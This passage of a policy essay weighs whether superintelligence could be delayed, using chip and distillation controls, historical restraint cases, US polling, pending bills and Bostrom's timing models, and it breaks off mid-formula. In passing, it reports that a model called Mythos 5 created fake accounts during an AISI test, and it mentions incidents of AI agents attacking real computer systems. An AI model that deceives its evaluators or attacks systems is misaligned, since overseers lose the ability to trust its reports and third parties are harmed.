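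OpenAI and Anthropic are also slowing these companies by getting better at blocking *distillation*, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. Chinese developers have relied on it. The Business Times reports that the blocking had partly caused Z.AI's delay before the chip rule added to it. The News International reports that DeepSeek's researchers expect to fall about nine months behind the best American models if they lose distillation completely, compared with three to six months now. It will be hard to separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing distillation.

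Distillation also helps explain why earlier controls achieved less than their supporters hoped. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut the controls by letting Chinese developers draw on the abilities of American models. But copying helps a company catch up with the leaders much more than it helps it overtake them. If a treaty stopped the leaders from training better models, there would soon be nothing new to copy, so a secret project may not get as far as the leaks in today's controls suggest.

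Z.AI's response to the shortage is more worrying for a treaty. While GLM-5.5 was late, the company released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion *parameters*, the adjustable settings in a neural network. Z.AI says a new design lets this model match others with two to three trillion. If that is right, a company short of chips got similar performance from a model roughly a third of the size. A limit on compute gives every developer a reason to look for similar improvements.

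For now, China can't easily replace the chips it has lost. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't make enough for customers at home. But the controls give China a strong reason to build more factories and stop depending on foreign suppliers such as TSMC. If it succeeds, inspectors won't be able to count its new chips reliably unless China lets them into those factories.

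## What history shows about holding back technologies

Even if inspectors could count every chip, people might refuse to give up something as valuable as advanced AI. Many think history proves they would. Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* disputes the common view that resisting AI is as hopeless as the hand weavers' resistance to mechanical looms.

One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that people never hold back valuable technologies. Estimating the chances of delaying AI is harder because it depends on how often people have succeeded in holding technologies back, how long their restraint lasted, and whether they gave up anything comparable to AI.

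### How researchers found their cases

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, looks for cases in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones to study.

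Jeffrey Heninger completed three studies, on nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner, saving many thousands of lives and billions or trillions of dollars. Nobody ran a challenge trial for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several in the usual way.

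The legal scholar Matthijs Maas defines restraint more broadly. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) includes any technology that people delayed or abandoned, whatever the reason. Examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet internet, and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas has described a list of about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper study. He thinks many of them resulted from cost, doubts about whether the technology would work, or political infighting, and only a few from real concern about danger or from treaty commitments.

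Both projects went looking for restraint, so neither can show how often people tried to hold a technology back and failed.

### Six cases

| Technology | What people held back | How long | Value forgone | Enforcement | Who defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Spread to more countries | Since 1970 | Security and prestige | Inspections, alliances, sanctions, military strikes | North Korea left the treaty; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined |
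| Biological weapons | Development and stockpiling | Since 1975 | A weapon of doubtful use to nuclear powers | A treaty without inspections; moral disgust | The Soviet Union; North Korea, according to the United States |
| Cloned or gene-edited babies | Pregnancies | About 30 years for cloning, 14 for modern editing | Little for cloning; perhaps much for inherited disease | National laws and professional norms | He Jiankui |
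| Nuclear power | New reactors in some countries | 35 years in the United States; since 1990 in Italy | Up to tens of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of lives a year | Safety rules and referendums | Nobody, since countries such as France never agreed to stop |
| Geoengineering | Use and most outdoor tests | Since the 1970s | Perhaps trillions of dollars a year by 2050 | Scientific norms, funding decisions and protests | A few small private releases |
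| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Production | Since the late 1980s | Modest, once substitutes existed | A treaty with trade limits, funding and air monitoring | Factories in eastern China |

*Nuclear weapons* are the case with the best figures. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme. About half launched one, and ten acquired usable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, leaving nine nuclear-armed countries with about 12,187 warheads in total, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026).

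About two thirds of the countries that considered building a nuclear bomb never got one. Fear of nuclear war explains only part of this. Some countries gave up because an ally promised to protect them, and others because of the expense. Some faced force. The timeline in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The History of Nuclear Proliferation* includes the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also under strain. North Korea withdrew in 2003, and *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) describes how this May's conference deadlocked over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022. More importantly for AI, governments kept nuclear weapons from most countries but didn't prevent their development. Five countries had tested a bomb before the treaty existed.

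Biological weapons show how badly an unverified ban can fail. The United States ended its offensive programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stockpile. It then negotiated a treaty with the Soviet Union, and the two governments removed on-site inspections from the British draft. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the treaty. They built up 40 to 50 facilities, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* puts the peak workforce at 25,000 to 32,000.

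Soviet leaders therefore cheated even though their rival had already disarmed, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would. American agents had for a time fed Moscow false reports that the US programme continued in secret, but Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that this deception didn't affect the Soviet decision.

In October 1989, the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. If he was the first to tell a foreign government about the programme, and it had employed 25,000 people since 1975, there was one disclosure for every 350,000 person-years of work. Both assumptions are crude, but even if disclosures were a hundred times as frequent, the rate would be about 0.03% per person per year, below the 0.1% used above as the pessimistic figure for a secret AI project. Exposure didn't end the programme. American and British officials pressed Moscow to close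 it on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991, and failed each time.

The treaty still has no formal verification, but CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. No country openly has such weapons, though Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reported that the US government believes North Korea has a secret programme.

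*Human cloning* has seemed possible since scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996. Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018, yet nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. Many countries ban the practice, but holding back was easy because few people want a clone and most attempts in animals fail.

*Editing embryos* is more tempting because it might prevent inherited diseases. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a survey of policies in 96 countries, found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies anyway. China imprisoned him, but Genetic Literacy Project's *Challenging bioethical taboos* (2024) reports that he has since resumed embryo research within international rules and that he predicts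 "society will eventually accept it". In response to commercial efforts to make the practice seem normal, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated a call by three scientific and industry bodies for a ten-year moratorium.

Nuclear power is the clearest case of people forgoing large, measurable benefits. Heninger's 2023 study for AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation*, found that the United States had completed no reactors begun after 1978, except for two begun in 2013. American regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s.

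Heninger estimates the loss by supposing that a fifth of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, came from nuclear plants instead of coal. With sensible regulation, nuclear power might be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, which would save $16 billion a year. Coal pollution causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, so the switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. If the new plants replaced natural gas instead, they would save little money and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

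Elsewhere, voters and politicians chose directly to give up nuclear power. Italians voted against it after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011. By one estimate, closing the first half of them cost $3.4 billion and caused 1,100 early deaths a year, while avoiding $0.2 billion a year in waste and accident risk.

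Heninger studied a form of *geoengineering* that involves spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), the companion study, estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists published little on the subject until 2006, when the prominent chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009.

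Geoengineering experiments were harder to restart. AEI's *The Promise of Geoengineering* describes a Harvard team's design for a balloon that would release a few kilograms of material and measure how it spread. The first flight, planned for Sweden in 2021, would only have tested the balloon, but the team cancelled it after opposition from activists and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. Governments won't use geoengineering because nobody has shown that it is safe, and opponents block the tests that could show this.

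*Ozone-depleting chemicals* differ from the rest because people gave up something they already used widely. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Rich countries had stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and helped poorer members pay for substitutes. In 2018, scientists used air measurements to show that someone was probably making one of the banned chemicals again. Other scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

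### What kinds of restraint these were

People restricted CFCs and embryo editing mainly because they were dangerous. Nuclear power in the United States seems to have slowed because of its cost, much of which came from safety rules. When a country gave up on nuclear weapons, it is often impossible to say how much this was due to principle and how much to being unable to afford to continue.

Restraint on nuclear power was also local. Italy did without it while neighboring France kept using it, and France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Local restraint would do little about superintelligence, which could be dangerous wherever someone built it. The bans on CFCs and biological weapons, and the restraint on cloning, are closer to global.

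Little of this restraint is clearly permanent. The restraint on CFCs comes closest, because good substitutes leave little reason to bring them back. Nuclear power is returning to favour in the United States, and Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) names companies, many of them from Silicon Valley, among the main forces behind the revival. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor geoengineering experiments. Research on embryo editing also keeps advancing. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), Knoepfler responded to new work at Columbia University by calling for a temporary moratorium.

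### Why AI may be harder to hold back

An AI company can sell what it builds, so the benefits of AI go more directly to the people who would have to give it up than the benefits of geoengineering do. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but Heninger puts the net gain to a single large country at around $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth as much. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who could capture the value of a technology the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

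AI may also be worth much more to armies than most of these technologies were. The United States gave up biological weapons when it already had nuclear ones, and Soviet biological weapons couldn't reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. The best military comparison is the atomic bomb, which the leading powers all built.

Rules on AI are also harder to write. The Montreal Protocol could list the chemicals it banned, and a nuclear power plant under construction is easy to recognise, but AI Impacts warns that a data centre training a dangerous AI might look much like one updating a search engine. It is also harder to find a safer substitute for superintelligence. Refrigerators work about as well without CFCs, whereas people want superintelligence because it could do what safer, narrower AI can't.

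Limits on AI are easier to break because trained models can be copied. Someone who steals a reactor design still has to build the reactor, but someone who steals a trained AI model can run it immediately on suitable chips. It may also be too late to establish a norm against developing AI. The taboo on geoengineering worked while the field was tiny, but AI already has a huge body of research and many people who have built careers on it.

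The most serious difference is that a single superintelligence might endanger everyone, so one developer's failure to hold back may be enough for disaster. By contrast, He Jiankui's defection led to a few edited babies, and two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one. If each of five AI developers independently had about a 68% chance of holding back, the same as the countries that considered the bomb, there would be only about a 14% chance that all five would hold back. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

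### Why AI may be easier to hold back

Controlling advanced chips could help limit AI as controlling enriched uranium helps limit nuclear weapons, since few companies can make the chips. For now, powerful AI requires large facilities and equipment that inspectors can track. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to carry over better under those conditions.

AI Impacts deliberately looked for cases of holding back a technology in which the harm would fall on someone else, so the people who held back were mostly being considerate or obeying rules. If superintelligence could kill everyone, its developers also have a selfish reason to hold back. Protecting the ozone layer is the best precedent, because its loss threatened every country, including the ones that made the chemicals damaging it. But governments acted only once they largely agreed on the danger, and they don't yet agree about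 AI.

Public fear can slow a technology more than the harm it has done would justify. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania killed nobody directly. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cites a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. The accident can't explain the whole fall, because American orders for reactors had already collapsed. Still, a frightening AI accident could plausibly do more to slow AI than years of argument, though the slowdown might not be a sensible one. AI Impacts notes that Chernobyl was a good reason to design reactors responsibly, but many people took it as a reason to abolish them.

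Regulators have an incentive to delay, because officials are blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. AI Impacts thinks this helps explain how ethics boards could hold up challenge trials that might have been worth trillions of dollars. An agency that licensed new AI models might become similarly cautious.

Holding back a technology can also slow the research that would make it cheaper. Engineers normally learn to build things more cheaply by building many of them, and nuclear engineers lost that chance. If governments stopped frontier AI for years, investors would probably put their money elsewhere and many researchers would change fields. Algorithms would improve more slowly, so a limit on compute would stay effective for longer. This effect would be weaker if researchers could make dangerous progress without selling anything, and AI Impacts is very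 uncertain whether they could.

None of the six cases shows worldwide restraint of a technology as valuable as advanced AI. Governments restrained biological weapons and CFCs almost everywhere, but those were worth much less. Governments wanted the atomic bomb more, and nobody stopped the most powerful ones from building it.

### Cases that nobody remembers

People remember the weapons that countries built and the treaties that failed, but a technology that someone considered for a year and dropped may be recorded only in an archive. Maas argues that this makes restraint seem rarer than it is. It also encourages a circular argument, in which people conclude that a technology was never worth building because nobody built it.

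Searching for cases of restraint creates the opposite bias, because anyone who looks will find some. A list of 160 candidates doesn't show how often people hold back unless we also know how many dangerous and tempting technologies they have considered. If the total were 320, they held back half the time, but if it were 3,200, they did so only 5% of the time. Nobody has made that count, and many of the 160 may not be real cases.

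People can only guess how valuable an unbuilt technology would have been. Nuclear-powered aircraft may have been useless, in which case cancelling them took little restraint. With nuclear power, French reactors show what other countries gave up. Nuclear power is therefore better evidence of restraint than a long list of abandoned weapons, even though only some countries held back.

### Years, decades and centuries

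Delays of several years have many precedents, including some expensive ones. Starting in time may be harder. Governments agreed on a treaty 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, and rich countries took almost another decade to end production. If premise 2 is right, an AI treaty that moved at that pace would take effect after transformative AI had arrived. Embryo editing is a better model, because many countries banned it before anyone could do it well. A product is easier to forbid before companies sell it and voters rely on it.

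Some delays have also lasted decades. The bans on biological weapons and on the spread of nuclear weapons are both more than 50 years old, and neither has required a global police state. But countries have violated both. The Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons for almost two decades, and a similar violation would defeat a ban on superintelligence. These cases show that a delay of decades is possible under favourable conditions, but they give little reason to think it likely for AI.

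There is very little evidence that societies can hold back a technology for centuries. Maas's examples include Japan's suppression of firearms, which lasted about 250 years but covered only one isolated country. He also mentions weavers, who did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, and English mill owners, who avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Neither of the last two delays was a deliberate policy, and AI researchers won't forget what they already know.

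No deliberate worldwide ban on a technology has lasted for centuries, but few were adopted long enough ago to have done so. A crude rule of thumb assumes that we are observing an arrangement at a random moment in its life, so one that has lasted *T* years has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting another *t* years. By that rule, a 50-year-old treaty has a 50% chance of reaching 100 years and a 5% chance of reaching 1,000. A ban on superintelligence would start with no track record, and each generation would have to decide again to keep it.

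## Whether voters and governments would support a delay

A government has to adopt a ban on superintelligence before later generations can decide whether to keep it. In the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, a lasting ban would almost certainly need an act of Congress, either signed by the president or passed over a veto by a two-thirds majority in both houses. Winning public support looks easier, because most Americans already think AI is moving too fast.

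### What the polls show

The Associated Press-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly".

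Small changes in wording can alter a poll's results, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. It leaves out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, which are sometimes wildly wrong. In all five surveys, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. The table shows three of them. The other two were by Gallup, which polled 3,270 adults in May, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which polled 1,320 in June and July.

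| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% equally both |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% harm, 34% good |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | How good or bad is AI for society? | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

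None of these questions is about catastrophe, and someone could be worried about AI in daily life because students use it to cheat. In September, however, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those who answered, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser infers that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That seems right, but they may think it is tiny. Someone who puts it at one in a thousand could reasonably be "somewhat concerned".

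Over half of US voters also oppose companies building superintelligence, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

People outside the United States are often more positive about AI. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In the United States, 35% said AI's impact on society today was negative and 10% said it was positive, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of the 37 countries it polled. These results suggest that American worry about AI isn't a good guide to what voters in other countries would support. They don't show that a treaty would be unpopular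 abroad, since someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still want superintelligence banned.

### Would people accept the cost?

People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without having to give anything up. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most also gave high importance to growing the economy. A long delay might force a choice between those goals, and the poll didn't ask people to make it.

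A Fox News poll came closer, finding that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. This is fairly good evidence that voters don't accept the race with China as a reason to hurry. However, "careful development" could mean a few more weeks of testing, and the question didn't include what voters would have to give up for it.

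RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37% of people would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. A cost of $60 a year therefore removed more than a third of the support. Support for a delay might drop in the same way if pollsters told people that it would shrink their retirement savings or make them wait longer for new medicines.

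But many voters would see some of the effects of delay as benefits. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect the country's workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A slowdown would do him little visible harm, at least at first. It would more visibly harm investors and people hoping for a cure.

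### How much AI moves votes

Few people voted mainly on AI in the midterm elections of November 2026. In a New York Times/Siena poll that let voters name any issue, less than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Industry-backed groups argued that people don't dislike AI enough to change their votes, while safety groups insisted that they do and ran new advertisements almost daily. Hashim and colleagues concluded that the truth was somewhere between these two positions.

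An issue can decide a close election even if it is no voter's main concern. If one voter in a hundred switches from one candidate to the other because of it, the margin changes by two percentage points. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, which suggests that candidates thought AI might have this effect.

Voters were much more decisive when data centres themselves were on the ballot. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counts 41 such measures across the country. Voters decided against data centres in all but one. Some measures were bans or moratoriums, while a measure in Perry, Ohio, placed financial and operational conditions on large operators seeking tax breaks.

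These votes are weak evidence of support for delaying AI, though they matter to AI companies, which need places to build data centres. In the Politico poll, 29% of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. A town that bans data centres also gives up very little AI, because its residents can still use models that run in another state. A national limit on training would be a different kind of sacrifice, because nobody could avoid it by building elsewhere in the country.

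Voters also don't know whom to trust with AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% thought Democrats would handle it better, 21% thought Republicans would, and 39% trusted neither party. Fox News found that 28% of voters thought technology companies should oversee AI, while 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress. A treaty would need a strong national authority to enforce it, and there is no sign yet that most voters want such an authority.

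### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published the most drastic American bill on 23 September 2026. As they summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it has four main parts:

- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Companies must stop developing advanced AI until a new federal agency is running and has set rules for doing so safely.
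- A person who breaks the ban or the pause can go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company can face the "corporate death penalty".
- The United States must seek agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

The bill therefore combines a permanent ban with a pause that ends once a condition is met. The pause could last much longer than its supporters expect, because a Congress that disliked AI could give the agency too little money to finish its rules.

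The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, objected that the ban goes too far. The bill's definition of superintelligence gives his objection some support. It includes any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to have them. This describes AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that it already describes the best models on sale. The ban also covers warning signs, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to deceive humans among them. Mythos 5, which created fake accounts during AISI's test, seems to have that capacity. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI, but it might stop much more than superintelligence.

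Some people who take the danger seriously also did not fully support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Others, including some in the technology industry, told Casar they opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. But several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. British lawmakers have also proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

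### Three milder bills

By December, members of Congress had put forward three other major proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power | Backing |
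|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast AI improves | Draft by two Democrats and one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without a licence | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal standards | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |

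The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a law for pacing AI development. It would let regulators limit the growth of models' abilities or the inputs used to build them, such as compute. Regulators could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let regulators ban fully automated research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that affected third parties.

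Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in 18 months. Successors to a model that can now complete a 40-hour task could then complete a 1,280-hour task, which is more than seven months of full-time work. The rules might then apply to a kind of AI that their drafters had never seen.

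### Who is resisting

President Trump is the most important opponent of delay. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", according to Roll Call. He has resisted warnings from company leaders who want more oversight, arguing that a slowdown would help China.

Many other Republicans also worry about China, but their voters give it less weight than one might expect. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of all adults thought competing with China should be a high priority. Worry about China can also build support for tracking chips, which a delay would need. In early December, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over the alleged diversion of its chips to China, which he said he had not known about. Politicians who want to know where every chip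 goes might later be more willing to accept a treaty that depends on counting them.

Companies can weaken a law while supporting regulation in general. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill would make developers test their most powerful models, publish the findings, accept independent evaluation and keep their systems secure, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could leave Congress unwilling to pass anything stronger. This is a real danger for supporters of delay, because politicians who have just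 passed one AI law may feel they have dealt with the subject.

The economy may be a bigger obstacle than lobbying. AFP describes Trump's policy as relying mainly on voluntary pledges and on orders meant to sustain an AI boom, which technology leaders say is driving the economy. The boom depends on investors who expect much better AI. Anthropic recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A president who ordered a long pause would risk being blamed for a stock market crash. If AI shares collapsed for some other reason, a pause would do less economic damage, but the government might then be desperate to revive the industry.

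### International steps

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He can't require any country to take part, and governments could meet his deadline by agreeing on principles and leaving the limits for later.

Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. A delay could not work without the United States and China. Their absence from such an undemanding agreement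 suggests that they are far from joining one that would stop their companies from training better models, although they may prefer to deal with each other directly.

### How quickly political will can change

American AI politics changed considerably in the second half of 2026. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. By December, none of the three major proposals would override stronger state laws. One would let regulators limit the pace of progress, a power no earlier bill had included.

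Despite Trump's speeches and his administration's objections to "control", the White House has also begun to exercise some control over AI. In October it created a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The same week, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said he supported a "kill switch" for AI that goes rogue, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The force has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the licences in the MONITOR Act as a formal version of what the administration already does.

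Public opinion hardly changed over the same period. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In February 2026, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that people may be growing more worried about the risks, but the size of the majority can't explain why politicians suddenly wrote stronger bills. Politicians were probably responding to other events, such as the calls by company leaders for a slower pace and the incidents in which AI agents attacked real computer systems.

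One advantage for supporters of delay is that most voters have been uneasy about AI for three years, so politicians who want to act don't have to persuade them first. A frightening accident could produce support for strict rules within weeks.

The issue could also split the parties. In a YouGov (2026) poll around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. The pollsters use different methods, so the gap may not really have grown from 5 points to 22. But YouGov also found a partisan gap in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks were very serious. If caution about AI becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans will have a reason to oppose it whatever they think of the danger. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill.

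Democrats will control Congress from January, but they can't override a veto without many Republican votes, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. *2028*, an essay by OpenAI's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026), calls AI the number-one issue of the next presidential election. Even if that is right, a president elected to slow AI down would take office more than a year after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. An early delay therefore depends largely on whether Trump changes his mind. That may be more likely than it sounds, because he could begin talks with China without Congress's permission.

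An indefinite delay would also have to last through many presidential elections. A law is somewhat protected from changes in public opinion, since repealing it is about as hard as passing it. American safety rules held back nuclear power for decades after most people had stopped thinking about Three Mile Island. But those rules worked without help from foreign governments. A ban on superintelligence would need every president to keep inspecting, negotiating and threatening sanctions, and one who lost interest could let it fail without repealing anything.

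## Whether a long delay would itself cost human potential

If governments overcame these obstacles and kept superintelligence banned for fifty years, they would hold off one threat to human potential but might create another. People who discuss the harm of delay often conflate three claims. The first is that a delay of a few years would do very little harm when measured over the whole future. The second is that a delay of several decades would do great harm to people now alive, because most of them would die before it ended. The third is that never building advanced AI might itself be a permanent loss. All three could be true, and they have different implications for policy.

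### What a few years cost in the long run

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that even a short delay in developing technology loses a vast number of possible lives. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of the stars to support an enormous number of happy lives, and that energy goes to waste until one does. But an existential catastrophe would lose all of those lives, so Bostrom concluded that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of one.

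A small reduction in extinction risk could make up for a long delay. Suppose a flourishing civilisation would last a billion years, with every year equally valuable. Starting it 10 million years late would lose 1% of the total value, about as much as raising the chance of early extinction by one percentage point. If the civilisation would last only a million years, a ten-year delay would still lose just one part in 100,000, and cutting the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would make up for it.

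The calculation assumes that nothing dangerous happens during the delay and the delay eventually ends. It also gives full weight to people who don't exist yet. Someone with a person-affecting view has much less reason to accept a long delay.

### What people alive now stand to gain

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would be best for people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and a superintelligence might find ways to cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom thinks building it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make.

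His simplest model offers only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

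(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any *x* below about 97%.

That figure depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Even with the 1,400 years, Bostrom's formulas give a limit of about 44% if people value each year 3% less than the one before.

### Choosing when to launch

People could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's next model, each year of waiting carries a 2.5% chance that a given person dies first, but research cuts the AI risk by a fixed proportion. The best wait, in years, is

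(1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

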